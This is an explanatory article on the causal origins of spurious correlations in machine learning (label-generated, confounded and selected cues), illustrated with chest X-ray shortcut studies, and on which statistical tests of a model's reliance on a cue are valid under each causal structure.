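# Causal types of spurious patterns and the benchmarks that test models' reliance on them

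## Spurious patterns, shortcuts and causal graphs

A spurious pattern is a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset but should not determine it. Machine-learning models learn whatever predicts the label (the answer the model has to give), so a model can score well by relying on such a feature and then fail on data where the feature no longer predicts the label. Researchers test for this with benchmarks, which are standard datasets with scoring rules. The label may cause the feature, a third factor may cause both, or the link may exist only because of how the data were collected. The source of the link affects what a given test can show about a model.

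Medical imaging supplies a well-documented case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, worked with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. Technicians often place a metal token in the corner of an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side, and the tokens tended to look different from site to site. Pneumonia rates differed too. The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so anyone who knew the hospital already knew a good deal about the label. A trivial rule that ranked patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the picture, reached an AUC of 0.861 on the two hospitals combined. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive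 case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one; guessing gives 0.5.)

A neural network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The higher combined AUC is probably due in large part to the network telling the two hospitals apart.

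### Correlation, cue and reliance

The summary "the network learned to read the hospital's marker" combines three claims about this case, one each about the data, the images and the model, and each claim needs its own evidence.

Pneumonia is more common at one hospital than at the other, so the data contain a correlation between hospital and pneumonia whether or not anyone trains a model on them.

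A cue is a feature of the input that a model could use to exploit the correlation. To find out whether the images contained one, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right on 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal token was not necessary for this. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The paper's well-known heat map, which highlights the token, comes from this network and not from the pneumonia network, so it is evidence only that the cue was available.

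A further experiment by Zech and colleagues provides evidence on whether the pneumonia network used the cue. They assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with the same overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had equal rates, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on images from the two hospitals and 0.641 on those from Indiana. We would expect this gap to widen as the hospital becomes more informative if the network uses the hospital to predict pneumonia. The Indiana figures are rough because that set contained only 39 pneumonia cases, but the gap is large.

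Even the cohort experiment measures reliance only indirectly. Reliance, strictly, is how much a model's output changes when the cue alone changes, and the experiment changed the training data, not the cue in a given image. A shortcut is a decision rule that uses a cue in place of the core feature, the part of the input that should decide the answer. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, also distinguishes spurious correlations, which are properties of the data, from shortcuts, which arise only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

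Attention to a spurious cue does not establish that a model relies on it. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined an image model's attention heads, the components that weight some regions of the input above others. One head concentrated on the top-left corner, where hospitals stamp text, in 123 of 200 chest X-rays. The model had so far been trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs, so this pattern cannot have come from learning that the text predicts disease. When they switched the head off in a classifier tuned for X-ray diagnosis, 5% of the predictions changed, at about the same rate whether or not the head had focused on the corner. Switching off three heads changed 10%, again with no specific effect. They explain this by proposing that other components carry the same information. That may be right, but the result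 would be the same if the classifier ignored the text.

Researchers also disagree somewhat about what makes a correlation spurious. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a correlation as intuitively spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines the term relative to the task. If the task is to recognize waterbirds by their anatomy, a watery background is spurious, however reliably waterbirds live near water. In medicine, the two definitions can classify the same cue differently. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) by inserting a chest drain, and a network may learn to detect the drain. Zech and colleagues point out that such cues, which reflect common medical practice, may even generalize well to other hospitals. The network would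 still be of little use in an emergency department, where patients with a collapsed lung arrive without a drain. The task-based definition handles this case better and is the one used from here on.

Newer models still rely on such cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model for images and text that was asked to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones. One of the top concepts behind its answers was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which are signs that a doctor already thought the patient was ill.

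### Causal graphs

The drain and the hospital token are both cues, but the disease causes the drain, whereas pneumonia does not cause the metal token. A causal graph makes such differences explicit. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable and each arrow runs from a cause to its effect, with no loops. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) define a cause in practical terms as something that, when changed, changes an outcome. In their example, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease, but handing out bookshelves would not improve anyone's gums. Drawing an arrow and leaving one out are both assumptions that the data alone cannot prove.

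Most of the analysis uses three small graphs, which differ in the effect of conditioning. Conditioning means looking at the other variables while holding one variable fixed. A researcher can do this by restricting the sample, stratifying or using regression, according to the glossary in *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs*.

In a chain, A → B → C, A affects C through B. For example, a collapsed lung leads to a drain, and the drain leaves a tube-shaped mark on the X-ray, so the disease and the mark are correlated. Among patients who have a drain, all have the mark whether or not the lung is still collapsed, so the mark gives no information about the disease. Conditioning on B removes the association, provided there is no other route from A to C.

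With a common cause, A ← B → C, neither outer variable affects the other. The hospital influences both which token appears in the image and how likely the image is to have a pneumonia label. It affects the label partly through its patients, since most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients, and partly through labelling, since the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. Conditioning on the whole common cause removes the association, so within one hospital the token should be uninformative. But the department is a second common cause, and conditioning on the hospital would leave it in place. Inside Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable scans from inpatient wards had a pneumonia label, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department, and a network could tell the two departments apart with no errors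 on the test images.

The common cause is also called a "confounder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that many machine-learning papers use that word for the cue itself, which can cause confusion. In this example, the hospital is the confounder and the token is the cue.

In a collider, A → B ← C, by contrast, the two causes are independent, and conditioning on their common effect makes them dependent. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Suppose ear infections and throat infections occur independently in the population. Among the clinic's patients, someone without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, because they must have come for some other reason. The same happens when inclusion in a dataset depends on both variables. Only people in the sample can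 be studied, so the analysis conditions on the collider even if nobody intended it to, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains.

### One table, three mechanisms

Let Y be the label and Z the cue, each either 0 or 1, and take a dataset of 1,600 rows:

| | Z = 0 | Z = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = 0 | 640 | 160 |
| Y = 1 | 160 | 640 |

Y and Z agree in 1,280 rows (80%). Here are three ways to get this table in expectation, though the counts in a real sample would vary around these values.

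- A label-generated cue, Y → Z. Y is a fair coin, and Z copies Y with probability 0.8.
- A confounded cue, Y ← U → Z. A fair coin U comes first. Y copies U with probability 0.9, and Z copies U with probability 0.875, independently. Y and Z agree when both copy U correctly or both get it wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.7875 + 0.0125 = 0.8.
- A selected cue, Y → S ← Z, where S records whether a row enters the dataset. Y and Z are independent fair coins, so 2,560 rows put 640 in each cell. Someone then discards three quarters of the rows in which Y and Z disagree, which leaves 160 in each of those two cells.

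No amount of staring at the table will reveal which of these happened, and more rows would not help. The ambiguity is not peculiar to these numbers. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved a general version for sets of binary variables. They compared models in which the variables influence one another, models in which hidden common causes drive them, and models in which they are independent causes of an effect on which the sample has been conditioned. With suitable parameters, all three give exactly the same probabilities. (Their first family has influence running in both directions, whereas in the label-generated case it runs only from Y to Z, but for a two-by-two table this makes no difference.)

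Telling the mechanisms apart requires information from outside the table. If the cue is confounded and U was recorded, splitting the rows by U removes the association between Y and Z. Among the 800 rows with U = 1, Z is 1 in 630 of the 720 rows where Y is 1 and in 70 of the 80 rows where Y is 0, which is 87.5% in both cases. Among the rows with U = 0, Z is 1 in 12.5% of cases whatever Y is. If the cue is selected, the missing information is the 960 discarded rows. Restoring them brings every cell to 640 rows, so Y and Z are no longer associated.

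The remaining method is to intervene: set Y by hand, leave everything else alone, and see what Z does.

| Mechanism | Share with Z = 1 where Y is observed to be 1, and to be 0 | Share with Z = 1 after setting Y to 1, and to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Label-generated | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% |
| Confounded | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |
| Selected | 80%, 20% | 50%, 50% |

Intervening on Y changes only the label-generated cue, because only that case has an arrow from Y to Z. In the confounded case, setting Y to 1 does not change U, so Z, which depends on U, does not change either. In the selected case, the 50% is the share of all rows with Z = 1 before filtering. If the filter still runs after Y is set to 1, it keeps every row with Z = 1 but only a quarter of those with Z = 0, so the share of the remaining rows with Z = 1 is again 80%.

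Setting Z by hand, however, leaves the label Y at 50% in all three cases (again before any filtering). Z does not cause Y under any of the mechanisms.

### Training and testing on such data

Ordinary training does not distinguish between the mechanisms either. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) pools the training data and picks the model f with the lowest average error,

$$\text{average error of } f = \frac{L(f(x_1), y_1) + L(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(f(x_n), y_n)}{n},$$

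where x_1 to x_n are the inputs, y_1 to y_n their labels and L the penalty for a wrong prediction. Nothing in the formula refers to how a correlation came about. On the table above, the rule "answer Z" is right 80% of the time under every mechanism. If the core feature on its own predicts the label less well than that, the shortcut has the lower error of the two.

Keeping the data in separate environments can expose the shortcut. Environments are data sources that share the same task but may differ in the strength of the cue. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs of cows from two countries, with green pasture behind the cow in 80% of pictures from one and 90% from the other. This difference suggests that the background is not what makes the animal a cow. Shuffling the two sets together, as is common practice, removes this evidence.

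An inverted test set goes further and makes the cue point to the wrong label. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tests text classifiers this way. If Y and Z disagree in every test row, the accuracy of "answer Z" drops from 80% to 0%. The size of the drop can depend on the mechanism. For a confounded cue, Grunenwald and colleagues make Z the opposite of U and leave the link between U and Y unchanged. In the example above, Y would still differ from U one time in ten, so "answer Z" would be right 10% of the time.

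Worst-group accuracy needs no new test data. It is the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and cue in the test set, here the four cells of the table. "Answer Z" averages 80% and has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Real gaps between groups are usually smaller. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a finding by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues that a network for detecting collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on images with chest drains and 0.770 on images without. Reliance on the drain would produce such a gap, but so would a difference in difficulty, if collapsed lungs without a drain tend to be smaller and harder to see. The two AUCs alone do not distinguish between these explanations.

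## How spurious patterns are classified by their causes

Most causal classifications of spurious patterns build on the three mechanisms described above: the label generates the cue, a common cause produces both, or selection makes the two correlated. They differ in which mechanisms they include and in what else they classify, such as the direction of the task or the change between training and test data. "Causal" also has two meanings in this literature, and "collider" has at least four.

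### The task and the cue

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction task "causal" if the input causes the label and "anti-causal" if the label causes the input. Predicting whether shoppers voted a product review helpful from its text is causal, because they vote in response to the text. Predicting a film review's star rating from its text is anti-causal, because the viewer's opinion of the film, which the rating records, shapes the words of the review.

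*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) distinguishes causal from anti-causal prediction by asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image before it was labelled. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so predicting that result from the photograph is anti-causal. Predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious" from the same photograph is causal, because the edit might well change the verdict. Labels taken from radiology reports, like the Mount Sinai pneumonia labels, are harder to classify. The radiologist looked at the image but may also have seen blood tests, in which case the label partly reflects the disease through evidence other than the image.

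Veitch and colleagues write Z for the information that should not affect the prediction, such as the genre of the film. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its output would stay the same had Z been different and all else equal. They divide the input into three parts. $X_Z^{\perp}$ does not depend on Z, and an invariant predictor uses only this part. $X_Y^{\perp}$ may depend on Z but has no causal link with the label. The remainder, $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, has a causal link with both. In the product reviews, where Z is sentiment, an enthusiastic reviewer might write a longer, more detailed review, and readers might find the detail helpful. Sentiment then affects the label through the length of the text.

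Models often rely on $X_Y^{\perp}$ anyway, because it stands in for Z, which predicts the label. Veitch and colleagues attribute the non-causal link between Z and the label to confounding or selection. As an example of confounding, they suggest that book reviewers may be more upbeat than clothing reviewers, which would make book reviews both more positive and more likely to get helpful votes. As an example of selection, they imagine a training set restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If only excellent horror films get that many but most romantic comedies do, genre predicts the score in the training set even if it does not among all films.

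They call the association "purely spurious" if Z and $X_Z^{\perp}$ together contain all the input's information about the label. The product reviews fail this condition if length matters in the way just described. They leave it to the analyst to judge whether the sentiment of those reviews is then a spurious feature.

Doctors insert a chest drain because the lung has collapsed, so the label causes the cue. Neither confounding nor selection has an arrow from the label to the cue, but *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma, 2022) includes one. It gives an attribute four possible relations to the label: independent, causal, confounded and selected. "Causal" here means that the label causes the attribute, and is unrelated to the causal tasks of Veitch and colleagues. Grunenwald and colleagues call the same relation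 "label-generated", which is clearer. An independent attribute, such as the angle of a randomly rotated handwritten digit, does not predict the label and so is not a cue. It can still cause errors if the test images have angles absent from the training images.

Kaur and colleagues also show that data from several environments can sometimes identify the relation, while a single pooled table cannot. Their procedure requires a record of every attribute, and the attributes that correlate with the label must all do so by the same mechanism. If the label is independent of the environment given the attribute, the relation is selected. Otherwise, the relation is causal if the input is independent of the environment given both the attribute and the label, and confounded if it is not. The procedure fails when the environment also correlates with the core features, for example because one hospital treats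 more women than another. Observed data then cannot distinguish the three relations, so someone who knows how the data arose has to specify which one applies.

### Shortcuts without a confounder

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines shortcuts in terms of the task and does not mention causes. Under this definition, a model takes a shortcut when it relies on a correlation, however strong, between the label and a feature irrelevant to the intended solution.

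The survey then sorts spurious correlations by origin. World-induced correlations exist outside the dataset, like the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds. Sampling-induced correlations come from how the dataset was assembled, as when every waterbird picture carries a photographer's signature and no landbird picture does. The survey attributes all sampling-induced correlations to selection bias, which is broader than selection in the sense used so far. If the signatures appear because one photographer took all the waterbird pictures, the photographer is a common cause of the signature and the label, so the correlation can arise without anyone discarding pictures.

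In the survey's causal graph for the waterbird example, the confounder is the core feature, the bird's characteristics. These determine both where the bird lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. Under this graph, a model with perfect information about these characteristics would not predict the label any better by also using the background.

But a shortcut does not need a confounder. In the survey's example, the chain A → B → C, one can predict B from C until something else changes C. If B is a collapsed lung and C is the drain that treats it, a network that predicts the collapse from the drain takes a shortcut even if the two have no common cause. The drain is a label-generated cue, which a researcher who looks only for confounders will miss. The survey also mentions predicting C from A, which fails if something else sets C. In that case the model uses an indirect cause of the label,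 which none of the three mechanisms covers.

Research on agents, which are language models that take actions over many steps, has produced a different classification. Many agents store records of past steps and retrieve them later. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) divides the spurious patterns that can result into explicit confounding, unmeasured confounding and collider bias. In its example of explicit confounding, an agent has a household task of the type "heat and place". The task type causes the agent to retrieve old records that mention a microwave, and it also independently makes "go to microwave" the right action. The agent may learn to go to the microwave whenever a retrieved record mentions one. Unmeasured confounding has the same causal structure, but the common cause, such as a preference the user never stated, is missing from the data.

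Whether a confounder is recorded matters in practice, because an analyst can split the data only by a recorded one. But the distinction depends on what the dataset includes rather than on the causal mechanism, so adding a column for the confounder would move a pattern from one category to the other. The scheme also excludes label-generated cues, because it counts an association as spurious only if no directed path connects the two variables, and a label-generated cue has a directed path from the label by definition.

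### Dataset bias in medical imaging

Castro and colleagues classify something slightly different, namely the ways in which training data can differ from the data a model meets later. They name five types of shift:

- Population shift: the patients differ, for instance in age or diet.
- Annotation shift: different annotators would label the same image differently.
- Prevalence shift: the disease is more common in one dataset.
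- Manifestation shift: the disease shows itself differently in the body.
- Acquisition shift: the scanner or the imaging protocol differs.

Such a shift does not always involve a cue, but two such shifts together can create one. In an example from Castro and colleagues, a research team collects prostate scans from mostly young men on a high-resolution scanner to train a model for clinics with older patients and weaker scanners. Image quality and age both depend on where the scan comes from, and the model may learn that image quality predicts cancer.

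Real datasets rarely differ in only one of these ways. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* considered the five types for a model tested at several sites and found all of them relevant. In the test sets, 36 of 78 cases from Duke were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory and 447 of 449 from the iCAD collection. Emory's patients were also younger than Duke's, and iCAD's were older. A drop in accuracy between these sites cannot by itself show which shift caused it.

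*No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023) considers sensitive attributes, such as a patient's sex, race or location, that leave traces in the image. These traces help to predict the label if the attribute has a causal path to the disease (a prevalence disparity), to the disease's appearance (a presentation disparity) or to the labelling (an annotation disparity). Each disparity can arise through a direct causal link or through selection.

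For each disparity, Jones and colleagues give one fair and one unfair example that cannot be distinguished using observational data alone. Age predicts the outcome in brain scans because it is a genuine risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Race may predict biopsy results in pictures of skin lesions because some groups have worse access to dermatologists, and only people who reach a clinic enter the dataset. A model should probably use the traces of age and ignore those of race. As a rough guide, Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model deployed in an unbiased setting and asking whether the causal path would still exist. Their scheme separates how a link arose from whether a model should use it, and a causal graph cannot settle whether the model should use it.

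*Revisiting Spurious Correlation in Domain Generalization* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) divides spurious correlations into two types, "fork-specific" correlation, which comes from a common cause, and "collider-specific" correlation. The table maps each scheme to the three mechanisms.

| Scheme | Label generates cue | Common cause | Selection | Categories that do not fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veitch and colleagues | – | confounding | selection | links through $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ |
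| Kaur and colleagues | causal | confounded | selected | independent |
| Grunenwald and colleagues | label-generated | confounding | selection bias | – |
| *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* | part of the chain A → B → C | confounder | part of "sampling-induced" | prediction from an indirect cause |
| *The Trap of Trajectory* | – | explicit and unmeasured confounding | collider bias (nearest match) | – |
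| Castro and colleagues | – | population and acquisition shift together | joint selection | the other shifts; selection on image or label alone |
| Jones and colleagues | – | prevalence and annotation disparities by direct link | disparities that arise through selection | presentation disparity by direct link |
| Qin and colleagues | – | fork-specific | – | collider-specific |

The label-generated column has the fewest entries. For Jones and colleagues, this follows from their subject, since a disease does not cause a patient's race. For the others, the missing entries are a gap, because treatment and other consequences of the label often produce cues.

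### Four things called a collider

The schemes agree that a collider is a common effect of two or more causes, but they put different variables in that position.

For a selected cue, the collider is the sampling rule, though Castro and colleagues add that not every sampling rule is a collider. If inclusion depends on the image alone, as when doctors order biopsies only for moles that look suspicious, the relation between whole images and labels does not change. If inclusion depends on the label alone, the labels change in frequency, but the images with each label look the same as before. A new association between image and label arises when inclusion depends on both, as in their example of curated benchmark datasets.

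In the anti-causal tasks of Veitch and colleagues, the collider is $X_{Y \wedge Z}$, a part of the input that both the label and the cue affect. For example, they suggest that the actor Adam Sandler might tend to appear in good comedies and in bad films of other genres. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 reviews for each combination of rating (good or bad) and genre (comedy or other), and that Sandler's name appears in 30 good and 10 bad reviews of comedies, and in 10 good and 30 bad reviews of other films. Genre does not predict the rating across all 400 reviews, but among the 80 that name Sandler, 75% of the comedy reviews are good, compared with 25% of the rest.

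A model conditions on the words of a review whenever it makes a prediction, so the dependence appears each time a review mentions Sandler. Nobody filtered these data, so there are no discarded rows to restore. The presentation disparities described by Jones and colleagues work the same way when they arise through a direct link. In one of their examples, patients in different places get an ultrasound scan at different stages of the disease, so location and disease both affect how the scan looks.

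In agent memory, the collider is a stored entry. An entry's content and the true cause of the right action may be independent in general, but if both affect what gets stored, they become dependent among the stored entries. This resembles a sampling rule applied by the memory system.

Qin and colleagues treat as the collider the learned representation, which is the list of numbers a network computes from an image before classifying it. They draw arrows to it from the spurious feature and the label, reasoning that training uses the true label.

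### Is Colored MNIST a collider case?

Qin and colleagues support their choice with an argument about Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour predicts the label. They first suppose that a common cause, L, links colour and label. In that graph nothing confounds the effect of the digit's shape on the label, and they prove that the relation between shape and label is the same in every environment. They take this to imply that a model trained on such data should perform well in new environments. They then train a model by ERM on a biased version, in which 90% of the 0s are red and 90% of the 1s are green, and test it on images without the bias. Accuracy falls sharply, although ERM exceeds 95% when training and test data have the same distribution. They conclude that the explanation must be a collider rather than a common cause.

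The conclusion does not follow, because the proof shows only that a model using shape alone would do equally well everywhere, and ERM does not restrict a model to shape. Under any of the mechanisms, a network that classifies by colour is right on 90% of the biased training images and 50% of the unbiased test images. A network that uses shape could in principle do better than 90% in training, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* points out that ERM tends to learn a shortcut when the shortcut is easier to learn. That tendency does not depend on the causal graph either.

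Qin and colleagues present the biased dataset as an example of a common cause, with L as the rule that pairs colours with labels. If that description is right, ERM failed in their experiment on data with a common cause, which they say should not happen.

Using data with known mechanisms, Grunenwald and colleagues compared ERM with invariant risk minimization (IRM), a training method that penalizes features whose link with the label varies between environments. On inverted test sets, ERM did worse than IRM for label-generated, confounded and selected cues on each of three text datasets. Poor results from ERM are therefore to be expected under any of the mechanisms.

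The arrow from the label to the representation is also doubtful. The failure to be explained occurs on new test images, where the network computes the representation from the pixels without access to the label. Labels do affect representations during training, because training adjusts the network to fit them.

Qin and colleagues also propose a remedy, which weights each training example by the inverse of the probability of its core feature given its spurious feature, and they report that it improves existing methods on several benchmarks. This improvement is not evidence for a collider, because the weighting removes the link between the spurious and core features whatever caused it. With 100 biased images of each digit, for example, the red images are 90 zeros and 10 ones. The zeros get a weight of 1/0.9 and the ones a weight of 1/0.1, so each group counts as 100 images. The same happens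 among the green images, so colour no longer predicts the digit.

In the simplest description of Colored MNIST, the label generates the colour. Grunenwald and colleagues model their own label-generated condition on this dataset. Qin and colleagues allow that an arrow from label to colour "possibly holds" if the designer decides that small digits are red and large ones green, but they then set that possibility aside. When a dataset is built by a program, anyone can read how the colours were assigned, so there is no need to infer the mechanism from a model's errors.

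### Causes and appearances

Many researchers classify cues by what they look like rather than by what caused them. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) lists background, texture and secondary objects as typical spurious features of images. Cues in text are usually called lexical (a particular word, or overlap between two sentences) or stylistic (punctuation, for example). Ye and colleagues formally define a spurious correlation in terms of the groups that labels and attributes form, without referring to what produced the correlation.

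Naming cues by their appearance has practical advantages. To change a cue, a designer needs to know that it is the background, for example, but not why cows stand on grass. Appearance also affects how easily a network learns the cue. Ye and colleagues describe a "simplicity bias" in which networks favour plain patterns such as backgrounds over the object's shape, even when both predict the label equally well. A causal graph doesn't show how easily a cue is learned. Two label-generated cues have the same graph even if one is a large tube across the chest and the other is a few faint pixels.

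A group-based definition also covers correlations that arise by chance, which none of the three mechanisms describes. In a small dataset, a feature can match the label by luck. Ye and colleagues count this kind of sampling noise among the origins of spurious correlations.

On the other hand, a name based on appearance can lump together features that a model should treat differently. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare a director's name in a film review with the word "not" in a test of whether one sentence contradicts another. Both are words that correlate with the label, and researchers have called both spurious. To separate them, Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities from causal theory:

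- The probability of necessity: in an example that has the feature and the label, how likely is the label to change if something else replaces the feature?
- The probability of sufficiency: in an example that has neither, how likely is adding the feature to produce the label?

They call a feature spurious to the extent that it is not sufficient. The director's name scores low on both probabilities, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A reader cannot tell whether "The differential will not grow" contradicts an earlier sentence without noticing the "not", so a model has to use the word and goes wrong only if it relies on that word alone. Word overlap between sentences also scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", and replacing "doctor" with "guard" in one of the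 sentences breaks both the overlap and the inference. But many sentence pairs overlap heavily without one following from the other.

*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) contrasts two views. One treats every simple correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious in language tasks, so it treats "not" the same way as the director's name. The other calls an association spurious only if it has no direct causal explanation. The causal view makes the more useful distinction here, but under it a single word can have both a legitimate and a spurious link to the label. "Not" predicts contradiction partly because of its meaning and partly because the paid workers who wrote the examples tended to negate a sentence when asked to contradict it.

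Causal labels can also be misapplied. Joshi and colleagues attribute the link between the word "Titanic" and positive reviews to a confounder, using the example of search engines returning positive reviews for famous films. But a search engine that picks reviews by fame and rating determines which reviews enter the dataset, so this is a case of selection.

Naming a spurious pattern by its appearance can hide its cause, as the image benchmark CIFAR-S shows. Its designers turned some of the photographs grey, so by appearance the cue is colour. Wang and colleagues found that training a network to discard this cue made it worse at recognizing the objects. Jones and colleagues suggest this happened because removing the colour also changed how the objects themselves look, which would make the pattern a presentation disparity. If so, a network that discards every trace of the greyscale may also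 lose part of the core feature.

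## Why the causal structure decides which test of reliance is correct

A direct test of reliance changes only the cue in an input and checks whether the model's output changes. This is easy when the cue is the colour of a digit but hard when it is the sentiment of a review. When researchers cannot make the change, they often use recorded data to check whether the model's outputs are distributed differently when the cue is present than when it is absent. They can compare outputs over the whole dataset or only among examples with the same label. These two comparisons can give opposite results for the same model, and which result to trust depends on how the cue came to be correlated with the label.

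### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues define formally what such a test is looking for. Let X be the input, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been had the cue Z been set to z and all else left alone. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all values } z \text{ and } z',$$

except perhaps on inputs that have probability zero. If X is a review of a comedy and Z is the genre, X(horror) is the review the same viewer would have written, with the same opinion, had the film been a horror film. Anyone can run f on any text, but nobody knows what that other review would have been. Each review in the dataset has one genre, so the data supply one side of the equation and never both.

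More data of the same kind would not reveal how many outputs would stay the same if the cue changed. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, show this for the simplest case, in which the cue and the output are each 0 or 1. Every input belongs to one of four types: the output is always 0, it is always 1, it copies the cue, or it is the opposite of the cue. Suppose the output is 1 half the time, whatever the cue. Half the inputs could be "always 0" and half "always 1", in which case changing the cue would change no outputs, or the output could copy the cue for half the inputs and reverse it for the rest, in which case every output would change. More generally, if a share λ of the inputs is "always 0", another λ is "always 1", and the other two types have 0.5 − λ each, the recorded data look the same for every λ between 0 and 0.5. The share of outputs that would stay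 the same is 2λ, which ranges from 0% to 100%.

### Deriving the test from the graph

Recorded data can still contradict invariance. An invariant predictor uses only $X_Z^{\perp}$, the part of the input that the cue does not affect, so if $X_Z^{\perp}$ is independent of Z, the predictor's output must be as well. Veitch and colleagues read the independences from the causal graph and prove the following for any counterfactually invariant f:

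- In an anti-causal task, where the label causes the input, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.
- In a causal task where the cue may be confounded but is not selected, $f(X) \perp Z$.
- In a causal task where the cue may be selected but is not confounded, and the association is purely spurious, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". A model passes the unconditional test, $f(X) \perp Z$, if its outputs have the same distribution at every value of the cue. It passes the conditional test, $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$, if this is true within each label.

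The tests differ because of colliders. In the confounded causal task, the only route between the core feature and the cue is $X_Z^{\perp} \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow Z$. The label Y is a collider on this route, so the core feature and the cue are independent, but holding Y fixed makes them dependent. In the selected case, the route is $X_Z^{\perp} \rightarrow Y \rightarrow S \leftarrow Z$. The dataset already conditions on the collider S, which makes the core feature and the cue dependent, and holding Y fixed makes them independent again. In an anti-causal task, Y lies between the core feature and everything else, so holding Y fixed always makes the core feature and the cue independent.

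The purely spurious condition is needed to rule out a cue that also affects Y through the input, as sentiment might through a review's length. Such a cue and the core feature would both cause Y, so holding Y fixed would make the two dependent on each other.

In fairness research, where Z is a protected attribute such as race, the unconditional test is called demographic parity and the conditional test is called equalized odds. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, add a case where neither test is correct. If a bank has data only on people whose financial records and protected class led them to that bank, inclusion in the data depends on the input rather than on the label. The correct test is then calibration, $Y \perp Z \mid f(X)$, which requires that the outcome not depend on the protected class among people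 who get the same prediction.

### Innocent models that fail the wrong test

A small example shows how the conditional test can go wrong. Let X_c and U be independent fair coins, let the label be Y = X_c AND U (1 only if both are 1), and let the cue be Z = U. The cue is confounded, because U causes both Y and Z. Four combinations are equally likely:

| X_c | U | Y | Z | Output of "answer X_c" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
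| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The model "answer X_c" does not use the cue. It outputs 1 half the time whether Z is 0 or 1, so it passes the unconditional test. Among the rows with Y = 0, however, it outputs 1 half the time when Z = 0 and never when Z = 1, because a row with Z = 1 and X_c = 1 would have the label 1. The model therefore fails the conditional test, even though changing the cue would never change its output.

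The conditional test also fails to detect reliance on Z here. A model that answers "X_c AND Z" is right in every row, so its output cannot vary with Z within a label. But changing Z alone would change its output whenever X_c is 1, which is half the time. The unconditional test detects this reliance because the model outputs 1 in half the rows with Z = 1 and in none of the rows with Z = 0.

The unconditional test misleads when the label generates the cue. Let Y = X_c, and let Z agree with Y 80% of the time, as in the table of 1,600 rows used earlier. The rule "answer X_c" is now always right. Its output is constant within each label, so it passes the conditional test. But it fails the unconditional test, because it outputs 1 in 80% of the rows with Z = 1 and in 20% of those with Z = 0, the same frequencies as the label itself. The result is the same if selection produced the 80% agreement,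 since the table is the same.

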